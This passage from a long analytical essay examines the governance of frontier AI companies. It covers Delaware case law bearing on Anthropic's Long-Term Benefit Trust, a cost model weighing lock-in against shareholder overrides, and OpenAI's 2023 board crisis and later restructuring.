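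*Stockholders Agreements* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, ranks the decision among the court's most consequential of the past decade. Delaware's legislature amended the law within about four months. Olshan's *Law360 Reports on Delaware Supreme Court Case to Protect DGCL* dates the amendment to June 2024, and it took effect that August, according to DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026). The amendment broadly allows companies to agree to such terms by contract if they could have put them in the certificate. But it did not cover lawsuits that had already begun, so Moelis still had to appeal.

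The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the company in January 2026, without deciding whether the terms had broken the law. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the court found the terms at worst voidable, not void. A void act never has legal effect and can't be repaired, while a voidable act stands until someone successfully challenges it, and the company can repair it or argue that the challenge came too late. The pension fund lost because it had waited nine years after the agreement without a good excuse. Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* reports that the court also cancelled a $6 million award to the fund's lawyers.

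In June 2026, the judge behind the 2024 ruling described the Supreme Court's new test in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026). On Laster's reading, an act is voidable rather than void if the company could have reached the same result by any lawful route, even one it did not take. Laster welcomes the change because a void act can have a "domino effect" on later ones. At Anthropic, for example, void Class T shares could mean that some directors had never held office, which would put the board's decisions in doubt. The new test makes it more likely that a company can fix a defect in a novel structure.

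*Goosehead* also involved a fallback clause. The founders of an insurance business could block major decisions while they held at least 10% of its shares. A settlement preserved much of that power but let the board act without the founders' approval when its fiduciary duties required it. In most cases the board would first have to give the founders notice and a hearing, and they could still argue in court that its duties did not require it to act without their approval. Laster notes that this gave the directors less freedom than they would ordinarily have. Such a clause makes an arrangement easier to defend, but it gives the people who rely on the founders' power, or on a trust's, less than they wanted.

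The 2024 decision did not threaten the Trust's main power, because Anthropic had written that power into the certificate. The trustees' access to information was more exposed to this kind of challenge because it comes from a separate agreement with the company, although a right to ask questions restricts a board much less than a right to forbid decisions. The choice of document was one of the few things the designers could get right in advance, and they seem to have done so.

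### What a pioneer gives up

Most companies avoid these problems by using the same terms as everyone else. In *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, the law professors Kahan and Klausner (1997) explain that a term becomes more valuable as more companies use it. Some of the value comes from past use, since earlier users have found the drafting errors, courts may have settled what the words mean, and lawyers and investors already understand them. Kahan and Klausner call these benefits learning externalities. Other benefits, which they call network externalities, come from companies that use the term at the same time or later, because their lawsuits will produce rulings that everyone with the term can use.

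The first company to adopt a new governance structure pays to design it, but most of the benefit goes to the companies that copy it. Suppose a structure costs $5 million to design and is worth $4 million to the first company and $2 million to each of ten companies that could later copy it. The total benefit would be $24 million, but the first company would lose $1 million, so it keeps the standard form and nobody gets the new one. Companies that already have a working term would also have to pay to change it. Law firms and underwriters, the banks that sell a company's securities, can reduce the problem because they can spread the cost of a new term across many clients.

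Kahan and Klausner tested these ideas on event risk covenants, which became common in bond contracts in the late 1980s. These covenants protect lenders if a takeover or similar event suddenly makes a company's debt riskier. They found moderate to strong support for the ideas that learning or network effects and switching costs influenced the terms. They also found that underwriters significantly affected what companies chose. These effects may be larger or smaller for a trust that a company sets up once, because a bond covenant is much simpler than a control structure and bond issuers often return to the same market.

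Anthropic's founders heard the usual form of this advice, which TIME summarises as innovating on the product but not on the structure of the business. By ignoring it they gave up several things:

- **Rulings.** No court has interpreted another company's trust of this kind, so Anthropic may have to pay for the first answers itself, probably in the middle of a crisis.
- **Familiarity.** Investors have to learn the structure before they can price it. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in the company's registration statement, including a warning that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers. Most of those pages would be there under any structure.
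- **Shared repairs.** Delaware's legislature acted quickly after Moelis, when other companies had agreements of the same kind. A flaw that affects only Anthropic might not get the same attention, although a company of its size has influence of its own.

The loss is smaller because Anthropic did not invent every part. Lawyers and courts know how a class of shares elects directors, and decisions about other companies will help with questions about those elections. Those decisions will help much less with a dispute over what the trustees owe to the mission, the company and its shareholders.

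The popularity of a term does not prove that it is good. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) argues that lawyers' own interests and ordinary mental biases can also keep standard terms in place. A lawyer whose client loses because of a standard clause can point out that everyone used it, while a lawyer who invented the clause will get the blame. *Moelis* gives another reason for doubt, because companies had used agreements like the one in that case for years before any judge examined the question that undid them in 2024. The standard form may protect founders from surprises but still not suit their mission.

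### Advisers who describe their own work

Much of the public reasoning about the Trust comes from people whom Anthropic hired, as Morley and colleagues openly say. Anthropic was still working with Wilson Sonsini in October 2026, when its registration statement listed the firm as counsel for the share sale. A firm in that position has reasons to praise the design, since it may want more work from Anthropic and may hope to offer similar designs to other clients.

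Besides having a financial interest, lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, so an adviser who found a serious weakness could not publish it without the client's permission. Even an honest adviser might describe a structure accurately but leave out the most useful thing they know. Their silence about flaws is therefore not evidence that there are none.

Outsiders can discount advisers' public praise much as they discount a quiet record. Suppose advisers would praise 95% of good structures and 85% of bad ones. Their praise would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it would raise a 50% chance that a structure is good to only about 53%.

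Advisers' admissions are more informative. Morley and colleagues disclose the company's right to withhold some information and the shareholders' failsafe, neither of which makes the design look better. Feldman, who helped with the design's early stages, told TIME that "even the best designs in the world sometimes don't work".

The reply to the worry about bias is that nobody else knows the design as well as the advisers, who have read every document and heard the arguments over each clause. Lawyers and professors who misdescribed a trust agreement would also damage their reputations once it became public. But until then outsiders had little to check their descriptions against, and as of early October 2026, three years after the launch, loops still had to guess how shareholders could dissolve the Trust.

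Critics who had no role in the design can supply some of what the advisers leave out. Fried and Reiter raise problems with the shareholders' power, which Morley and colleagues mention only as a safeguard. In the podcast interview *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, whom Anthropic does not name among its advisers, discusses what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Independent scholars have less reason to please the company, but they also have less information and may base an argument on a clause that has since changed.

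It makes sense to rely on the advisers mainly for what the documents contain and why, and to check even that against the documents once they are public. Their expertise helps much less in predicting whether trustees will stand up to founders and investors, because that depends more on people and pressures than on drafting, and the advisers had no earlier trust of this kind to learn from.

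## Who should be able to change or cancel the structure

Anthropic's lawyers expected to get some of the design wrong, so they also had to decide who could correct it. If shareholders can cancel a trust, they can do so when the trustees are incompetent, but also when competent trustees have just blocked the company's most profitable model. Overseers exist to make decisions that powerful people dislike, so those people are most tempted to override them when they do their job. The alternative, lock-in, makes a structure hard to change even if it is badly designed, and it protects bad trustees as well as good ones.

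### A simple model of the choice

Suppose founders can choose either complete lock-in or an override that always removes a flaw if there is one. Lock-in leaves any flaw in place. The override creates a different risk, that somebody uses it wrongfully to cancel a structure that was working. Lock-in is the better choice when

chance of a flaw × cost of the flaw < chance of a wrongful override × cost of a wrongful override.

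Suppose the structure has a 30% chance of a flaw that would do 100 units of harm if locked in, and allowing an override carries a 10% chance of a wrongful one that would do 400. The expected harm is 30 from lock-in and 40 from allowing an override, so the founders should lock the structure in. The two options are equal at a 40% chance of a flaw, and above that allowing an override is better.

Anthropic's advisers chose a middle option, in which the required supermajority of shareholders grows over time. Morley and colleagues write that the increase is meant to "reflect the accumulation of experience and the increasing need for commitment" as the technology becomes more powerful. The model supports the point about experience if experience makes an undiscovered flaw less likely. A fall in that probability from 50% to 30% would justify moving from an override to lock-in. But a few years of routine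 work may expose a clumsy procedure for filling board seats while revealing almost nothing about how trustees would behave in a serious conflict. A threshold that rose after the trustees had handled a real dispute would fit the advisers' reason better than one that rises on a fixed date.

The point about powerful technology is weaker than it looks, because poor trustees can also do more harm at a more powerful company. If both harms double in the example with a 50% chance of a flaw, the expected harm is 100 with lock-in and 80 with the override, so the override is still better. Money is a better reason for a rising threshold, because as the company becomes more valuable, a cautious decision costs shareholders more, and they are more likely to cancel a structure that works. If the chance of a wrongful override rises from 10% to 15% and the harms stay at their original levels, the override's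 expected harm becomes 60, compared with 50 for lock-in, so lock-in is better even with a 50% chance of a flaw.

The model leaves out several things, starting with supermajorities. Assume again a 30% chance of a flaw. If a high threshold cuts the chance of a wrongful override from 10% to 4% but prevents shareholders from correcting one flaw in three, the expected cost is 16 + 10 = 26, which is lower than under either lock-in or the unrestricted override. If the threshold cuts the chance only to 6% and blocks half of all corrections, the expected cost is 24 + 15 = 39, and lock-in is better. A supermajority is therefore useful only if the voters can tell a flawed structure from one that is merely expensive, and that depends at least as much on who votes as on the percentage required.

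An override can do damage even when nobody uses it, because trustees who fear it may drop justified decisions. If this happens in a further 5% of cases, at the same cost of 400, the expected cost of the unrestricted override rises from 40 to 60. The same fear may also stop trustees from making bad decisions, which would lower the expected cost.

Finally, the choice is permanent in the model, but in practice founders can start with an override and lock the structure in later, whereas they may never be able to undo a lock-in. This favours starting with an override, but whoever holds it may refuse to give it up. Anthropic's advisers addressed this by writing the increase into the rules at the start.

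### Every known override of the Trust

The Trust's power depends on two documents. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation creates the Class T stock and its right to elect directors, and the trust agreement specifies who the trustees are and what they may do. Changing either could weaken the Trust, and each has its own amendment rules. Outsiders learned about the certificate first, because Delaware provides copies on request. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the AI Lab Watch blog, obtained it in June 2024 and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

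| Period | What could change | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| From 2023 until the Trust could elect a majority of directors | The trust agreement | The trustees and the company's directors |
| From 2023 | The trust agreement | The trustees and the shareholders |
| From 2023 | The trust agreement, without the trustees' consent | A supermajority of shareholders, growing over time |
| Certificate as of June 2024 | The Class T stock's rights | A special threshold of shareholders, and 75% of the directors |
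| Certificate as of October 2026 | Conversion of Class T stock into ordinary shares | The Trust, and a supermajority of several classes of shares |
| After the flotation | The Trust's decisions, on Mowshowitz's reading | The co-founders and employees together |

The same post reports the condition about directors, which became more protective as the Trust gained seats. On a board of five, 75% means four directors. While the Trust could elect only one director, the other four could meet the condition without that director. Once it could elect two, those two together could block a change.

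The shareholder threshold is harder to establish. An automated fact check on the Longterm Wiki from May 2026 found that, until November 2025, one way to change the provisions on the Trust required 75% of the voting power, excluding non-voting preferred stock and the Class T stock. Another relied on majorities among the founders and the holders of preferred stock. The 75% threshold appears to come from the certificate. Fried and Reiter, also writing in May 2026, could not find the supermajority that lets shareholders amend the Trust itself.

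The certificate gave the Trust some protection against indirect attacks. In early 2026, the company needed the Trust's consent to change the number of directors, unless the Trust elected at least half of any new ones. With four directors out of seven, the Trust would keep its majority under that rule however many seats the company added. Its protection against a sale was weaker. Fried and Reiter found that the trustees would get only five days' notice before certain major transactions, and in that time they would have to persuade the directors they had elected or replace them.

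loops found no provision in the October 2026 certificate that let shareholders overrule the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still private then. So was a voting agreement that the Trust had apparently signed, which might restrict its choice of directors. loops thought that Anthropic might publish both as part of the flotation.

The IPO added a vote for employees. Anthropic issues them Class E stock, which carries no claim on profits. Holders can vote "only on certain limited matters", according to the cover of the company's registration statement. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's summary of the filing, describes these matters as specified protections. Neither description gives how large a majority employees need. The vote matters a great deal if Mowshowitz is right about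 the co-founders and employees.

The filing also provides for the Class T stock disappearing or passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. KSL quotes the stated reason, which is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules. But those rules require only balancing, and the company would have lost the body whose job was to choose directors who take the balancing seriously.

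### Is the Trust powerless?

Before seeing the certificate, Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that outsiders had no reason to believe the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic had said that a large supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust, but not how large it had to be. A few investors, perhaps including Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach the threshold easily. Trustees who knew this might never oppose those investors.

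Stein-Perlman also treated Anthropic's silence as evidence that the Trust might be weak. He argued that publishing a percentage would do the company almost no harm unless it made the Trust look weak. He wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement and commit to announcing any changes, and suggested that a report from an outside auditor might be enough. He accepted that someone else might need to step in if the trustees acted illegitimately, and did not argue for giving the Trust as much power as possible.

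One reader of the post disagreed with part of it, suggesting that the terms might be strong and that Anthropic might have kept them private so that investors wouldn't fear a sudden upheaval like the one at OpenAI in 2023. The same reader conceded that major investors probably knew the terms already. Private companies seldom publish their shareholder agreements, so Anthropic would probably have stayed silent whether the terms were strong or weak, and its silence is only slight evidence for either.

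Another reader objected to the word "powerless", arguing that a power others can sometimes defeat is still a power. The Trust would be powerless, in this reader's view, only if investors could stop it trivially, for example by a simple majority, and the reader put the chance of that below 5%. The reader compared the Trust to an American president, whose veto Congress can override. Someone replied that the veto does little if the opposing party has a disciplined supermajority. That reply is right about practical power, because a 75% threshold that protects trustees well when thousands of investors with different aims hold the votes gives them little protection when three allied funds do.

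The readers also argued about whether OpenAI's board had been powerless to remove Sam Altman. One pointed out that for days after the dismissal, prediction markets often put the chance of Altman's return below 50%, so the board might have won under slightly different conditions. Another answered that the odds reflected only what traders knew, and that the board might have been certain to lose for reasons traders could not see, such as the strength of Microsoft's position. One failed attempt cannot settle this because it does not show how often similar attempts would fail.

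Reading the certificate removed few of Stein-Perlman's worries, though he took the absence of anything bad in it as a small point in Anthropic's favour. He had also worried about the clause that lets some shareholders "enforce" the Trust. He later said he had been told that this is normal in Delaware and matters only if the Trust breaks its own rules, but he had not verified it. The explanation is plausible, because somebody has to be able to enforce a purpose trust. Enforcement means holding trustees to the Trust's rules, unlike an override, which lets shareholders change those rules.

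Amazon and Google are a smaller threat than he feared, at least since the company went public. Lichtenberg reports that both hold Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them, although it converts into voting stock if they sell it to an unrelated buyer. They could use an override only if it counts non-voting shares or otherwise needs their consent.

The co-founders now matter more because they hold 50.1% of the general vote. If the override counts ordinary votes, outside investors cannot reach any supermajority without them. The co-founders would need about half of the other votes to reach 75%, and about 70% of the other votes to reach 85%. If Mowshowitz is right that employees' support is enough, the co-founders would not need outside investors.

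Investors are therefore less able to cancel the Trust against the founders' wishes, and the founders may be better able to cancel it themselves. This is reassuring if investors are the main danger, but worrying if the trustees ever need to restrain the founders.

Employees would be an imperfect check on the founders in such a dispute. They know the company well, and many joined because of its mission. But Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 Harvard Law Review note for the argument that employees paid in shares care more about profit than about a social mission. OpenAI's staff also sided with the chief executive in 2023. The employees' vote would be a better test of whether the structure is flawed if the ballot were secret and they could vote only after hearing from the trustees.

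### The case for letting investors end it

Fried and Reiter defend the override that Stein-Perlman distrusted. They call such trustees and nonprofit directors "agents without principals", because they answer to nobody, and a company cannot pay them for results. Fried and Reiter think a public breakdown is much less likely if investors can remove these overseers. Fried told Gioino that trustees "don't want to be thrown out", so they could still push the company in a certain direction, but not too far.

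The record gives this argument little support. Fried and Reiter list other possible reasons why Anthropic has avoided a breakdown, including its youth, the people in charge and the Trust's limited powers. They say they do not know which is right but remain confident that the override substantially reduces the risk. At the roughly 8% yearly rate of breakdowns at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, a company with no override would have a 78% chance of going three years without a breakdown. Fried suggested to Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic if its structure works for 10 or 15 years. At the same rate, a company with no override would still have a 43% chance of going 10 years without a breakdown and a 29% chance of going 15.

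Their theoretical argument is stronger. The trustees could sincerely but wrongly believe that the company should stop all frontier research. They would have broken no rule, because the Trust's purpose leaves them to balance safety, profit and other people's interests. A lawsuit would probably fail, and they would choose successors who agree with them, so nobody could correct the mistake without an override. This is a good reason for somebody to have an override, but it does not show that investors should have it, since they would have nearly as strong a reason to remove trustees who were right.

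Supporters also say that investors would not fund a company whose overseers they could never remove. Fried said the override is what makes Anthropic's arrangement workable. Some founders seem to share this concern. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two former OpenAI leaders, started companies without such overseers.

Investors have often been less demanding than this suggests. OpenAI's business was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, although its investors had no override of this kind. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion, after fees, from its flotation and a simultaneous private sale, even though the public shares carry almost no influence. Some buyers had other reasons to invest, since Google, which bought about $10 billion of stock, and Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion, also finance or supply the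 company. The claim that investment is impossible without an override is therefore too strong, although an override may still make money cheaper or easier to raise when investors are less enthusiastic about AI.

One reader of Stein-Perlman's post proposed letting shareholders keep the override but giving small ones more weight, for example by making each shareholder's votes equal the square root of their shares. An investor with a million shares would then have 1,000 votes, while 100 employees with 10,000 shares each would together have 10,000. But the investor could also get 10,000 votes by splitting its shares equally among 100 shell companies. The reader suggested cancelling a share's voting rights when its original owner transfers it, but recognized that this might cause problems if the company went public.

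### Other ways to correct mistakes

A sunset clause ends an arrangement on a set date or after a set event. Anthropic's founders accepted one for their own voting share, which disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining in the company that holds it. The Trust's share has no expiry date. This difference makes sense because the case for founder control depends on particular people, while the case for the Trust is supposed to outlast them. A fixed end date would also weaken a trust in its last years, since managers who disliked its decisions could wait for it to expire. Letting shareholders vote on renewal would give them a new way to pressure the trustees. It may be better to put the sunset on the override, so that shareholders can cancel the trust only in its first ten years. That would allow time to find flaws early, but it would leave later trustees without a check.

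Scheduled reviews avoid this problem because the structure continues unless somebody decides to change it. An outside reviewer could examine the documents every three years, interview trustees and former staff in confidence, and publish recommendations. Because the dates would be fixed in advance, most reviews would not coincide with a fight over a particular model. The trustees' one-year terms already provide for regular review of the trustees, but not of the rules. The company can ignore a review, so the rules should at least require it to answer each recommendation publicly.

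Another option is to require a public official's consent to any change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have this kind of role at OpenAI, through the conditions they attached to its restructuring. An official has no shares to protect and can refuse a change that everyone at the company wants. But officials have limited staff and face political pressure, and Fried and Reiter doubt that attorneys general would have the will, means or influence to protect the mission effectively. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify its terms. Officials may also have other priorities, as Pennsylvania's attorney general did at Hershey.

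A delay may be the most useful of these safeguards because it affects the two kinds of override differently. Suppose shareholders can cancel a trust by a large majority, but their vote takes effect only after a year, and the trustees keep their powers until then. The shareholders can still fix a lasting flaw in the structure, but if they only want to release a model that the trustees have blocked, the model will probably be out of date by then. The year also gives employees, journalists and regulators time to find out why the shareholders voted as they did.

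Suppose that in the model, a one-year delay cuts the chance of a wrongful override from 10% to 4%, and living with a flaw for that year does 20 units of harm. With a 30% chance of a flaw, the expected harm is 22 units (16 from the risk of a wrongful override and 6 from waiting), less than under lock-in or an immediate override. The figures are invented, but the delay would remain better than lock-in until the harm of living with a flaw for that year reached about 47 units, nearly half the harm of never fixing it.

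Anthropic's plans for its board include a weak form of delay. Once the founders' voting share is gone, the board will be staggered, with three-year terms. This slows changes to the board, but not necessarily changes to the Trust.

A delay works badly when the trustees' mistake needs to be corrected quickly, for example if they block a security repair or a fundraising round the company needs to avoid running out of money. Drafters could add an exception for emergencies, but shareholders who wanted to cancel the trust quickly would then have a reason to call their dispute an emergency. Someone other than the shareholders and the trustees, such as a court or an arbitrator, would have to decide whether the emergency was real.

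## What OpenAI's record shows

Nobody had the legal power to overrule OpenAI's nonprofit board in November 2023, yet the board reversed its most important decision, the firing of chief executive Sam Altman, within four days. This is the only public case in which overseers of a frontier AI company used their strongest power against a chief executive who fought back.

### The structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary and limited what its investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI called the subsidiary a capped-profit company and expected to set lower caps for later investors.

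The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the directors owed their duty to the mission. The subsidiary's operating agreement warned investors that the business might never make a profit and had no obligation to, and advised them to think of their money as something like a donation. Most directors had to be independent, meaning they held no shares in the business. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote.

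Three directors had left during 2023, and the other six had not agreed on replacements. Of those six, Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the outsiders had four of the six votes, just enough to dismiss Altman.

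### From the dismissal to the return

On Friday, November 17, at about noon San Francisco time, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board was dismissing him. In its public announcement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no examples. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

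On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote to staff that Altman's firing was over a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or anything to do with the company's finances, safety or security. Investors began to press for Altman's return. Employees had money at stake too, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms without Altman.

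Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. Murati and other executives wanted him back, but the talks failed. The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

On Monday employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless Altman returned and the directors resigned. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees joined the threat, Gioino reports. Sutskever also signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Shear, who had asked the directors for their reasons before taking the job, wrote that they had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

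The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman became chief executive again, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also became a director. The departing directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

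The directors said almost nothing in public during these days, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without evidence, while their savings and possibly their jobs depended on the choice. Toner later said that the directors had kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them once he knew. That explains why they did not warn him, but not why they had no account ready for the staff on Friday afternoon.

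### The outside review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers found that the earlier board dismissed Altman because their relationship had broken down and trust had been lost, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. They concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the board had acted quickly, without telling important stakeholders in advance, completing an inquiry or letting Altman respond.

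This is good evidence about the procedure, because the lawyers could read the directors' messages and had no obvious reason to invent procedural faults. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the lawyers' client was the new board, which needed a stable company, and Altman rejoined that board on the day the summary came out. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders cannot see the reasons the directors gave for losing trust in Altman.

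Toner gave examples in a podcast interview two months later. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that on several occasions he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If the last charge is true, trust and safety are largely the same issue, because directors cannot oversee safety processes if they cannot believe what they are told about them.

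### What Musk v. OpenAI added

More evidence came from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, alleged that its leaders had turned the charity into a business for private gain. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, but the case had already forced several people involved in the 2023 crisis to answer questions under oath.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, in which he began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Much of the memo relied on material from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of its claims with the people they concerned. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.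 He had not expected the staff to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. He said that, in the days after it, the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI.

Gioino reports that former directors told the court Altman had misled them. Their testimony matches what Toner had said two years earlier, although they lost their seats over the dismissal and so have an interest in defending it. The evidence makes the dismissal look less impulsive and worse prepared than it did in 2023. The directors had a long written case against Altman, part of it second-hand, but no plan for the reaction to his dismissal.

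The testimony also showed that the board depended on insiders. Its outside members learned of the alleged conduct because two senior executives decided to tell them. Murati then wanted Altman back and Sutskever changed sides, leaving the directors without the people who could have vouched for the allegations.

The verdict left several governance questions open. Musk was a donor with a private grievance, and the jury could reject his claims without deciding whether the directors had been right about Altman or whether a nonprofit can control a business of this size. It also did not rule on how the present board would behave in a conflict. State attorneys general can still bring their own suits.

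### Why the board lost

Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School judges the structure by its result. He told Gioino that the directors thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, and that Altman is still there while the safety-minded directors and several leading researchers have gone. The mission was worse off by the directors' own standard. On this reading, nonprofit control failed because it let people whom nobody could remove take a step they could not complete.

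The outcome was much as Fried describes, although D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, kept his seat. But it is unclear how much of it was due to the nonprofit structure. Employees of an ordinary company can also threaten to resign when its board dismisses a popular founder, whoever elected the directors. The structure probably did matter in one respect, because a board elected by investors would have been more likely to consult them first, and would then have either gained their support or dropped the plan.

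Others conclude that the board had the legal power to remove Altman but lacked the practical power to keep him out. The evidence for its legal power is strong. Altman left office on the day the directors told him to, they replaced him twice, no court found that they lacked the authority, and he returned only because they agreed to it. But they could not keep him out because most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and its computing power, which came from Microsoft. Microsoft also had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, and Nadella said that week that his company could carry on the work even if OpenAI disappeared.

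Roberto Tallarita, also of Harvard Law School, argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Harvard Business Review, December 2023) that even inventive structures struggle to contain the profit motive, because people who expect to gain from a company's growth find ways around a board that opposes them. He also warned that independence from investors doesn't guarantee concern for the public. Directors without shares have less reason to chase profit, but that alone doesn't give them the motive or skill to judge safety well.

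The pending share sale fits Tallarita's argument, since it gave almost every employee a financial reason to want Altman back. But money may not have been the main reason, because the staff also liked Altman, had heard no explanation from the board, and feared the company would collapse. One letter signed by nearly everyone isn't enough to separate these motives. A good test would have been a similar dismissal with no share sale pending, or one that the directors had explained well.

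Perhaps the structure was sound and the directors used it badly. WilmerHale's criticisms and Sutskever's testimony both support this. The directors could have hired an outside investigator, prepared a statement of reasons, spoken to Microsoft and settled on a successor who wanted the job. They replaced Murati as interim chief executive after only two days. A more experienced board could have avoided each of these mistakes, and three more independent directors might have brought that experience.

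The directors' defenders can answer that most of these steps would have alerted Altman, who might then have organised the same revolt before the vote. A structure is also not very sound if it works only when part-time directors secretly outmanoeuvre a skilled chief executive. The mistakes may well have decided the outcome, but they did so because the board started with so little support.

Finally, the episode may not have tested safety oversight. According to the review, Lightcap's message and Shear's statement, safety was not the cause, and no director is known to have been trying to stop a particular model. If that is right, the events of November 2023 are weak evidence about whether a committee could block a release, which is a smaller demand than removing a chief executive and might provoke less resistance. By Toner's account, the directors acted because they believed the chief executive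 had made oversight impossible, not because they were fighting over a dangerous product. That tested their power to replace him, on which their other powers depended, because management has to carry out whatever a board decides.

These readings are compatible. The evidence best supports a combination in which the legal power was real but the practical power was weak, and poor preparation weakened it further. Nobody knows whether good preparation would have been enough.

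### From the capped-profit company to the present structure

OpenAI remained under nonprofit control immediately after the crisis, but investors' terms pushed it towards abandoning that control. In October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. Part of a larger 2025 round, led by the Japanese group SoftBank, depended on a restructuring by the end of that year. Investors with no votes could therefore influence the company's constitution by attaching conditions to money it needed. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's for-profit arm was the best people could do given the earlier choice of a nonprofit, and that no one had ever judged it the best possible arrangement.

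OpenAI published its first plan in December 2024, when Musk was already suing the company. Former employees and academics opposed the plan in open letters, and OpenAI held talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In May 2025 the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It completed the change, which it calls a recapitalization, in October 2025.

| | November 2023 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
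|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | Its shareholders, with the nonprofit as one of them | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| What the nonprofit receives | Profits above the caps | Shares, at a value for advisers to assess | 26% of the shares, and a warrant for more |
| What directors must put first | The mission | Nothing; they balance several interests | The mission, on safety and security issues |

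The attorneys general had leverage because they could have sued to stop a charity from giving up its assets for too little. Besides the Foundation's appointment power and the special rule on safety, they obtained advance notice of important changes. They also required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the business's board. The chair of the safety committee counts as one of the two and may observe the business board's meetings. Under the 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have mainly run charitable programmes, so officials and outside critics together changed the outcome substantially. OpenAI also dropped "safely" from its mission statement. This alarmed some critics, but Fried considers it minor because the officials' conditions still require attention to safety.

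The officials did not save the caps, and losing them changed the nonprofit's incentives. Suppose the caps for all investors and employees had added up to $1 trillion, and the nonprofit would have received nothing until the business had paid that out. With 26% of the shares, the nonprofit is better off than it would have been under the caps unless total payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion. If payouts reached $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps but would now get $2.6 trillion, before counting the warrant, which pays only if the company's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years.

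Under these assumptions, the old nonprofit would have lost little from an ordinary delay, because it had no claim on the first trillion dollars. Now a delay that costs shareholders $10 billion costs the Foundation $2.6 billion. The Foundation has a larger budget for good works, but it also has a stronger reason to avoid the decisions it was given control to make, such as delays.

### The committee and the two boards

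OpenAI created the newest part of the structure, the Safety and Security Committee, in May 2024, with Altman among its members. That August, the committee's job was to make recommendations on critical safety decisions, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*. In September, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, became its chair. OpenAI also gave it the power to delay a release that month. The memorandum with California's attorney general then made it much harder for the company to take that power back quietly.

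Fortune (2025) describes a committee of four people who can halt the release of a system they find unsafe. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns go beyond catastrophe to "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which could include a chatbot that harms users' mental health. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may help members speak freely, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing the evidence they would need to judge them.

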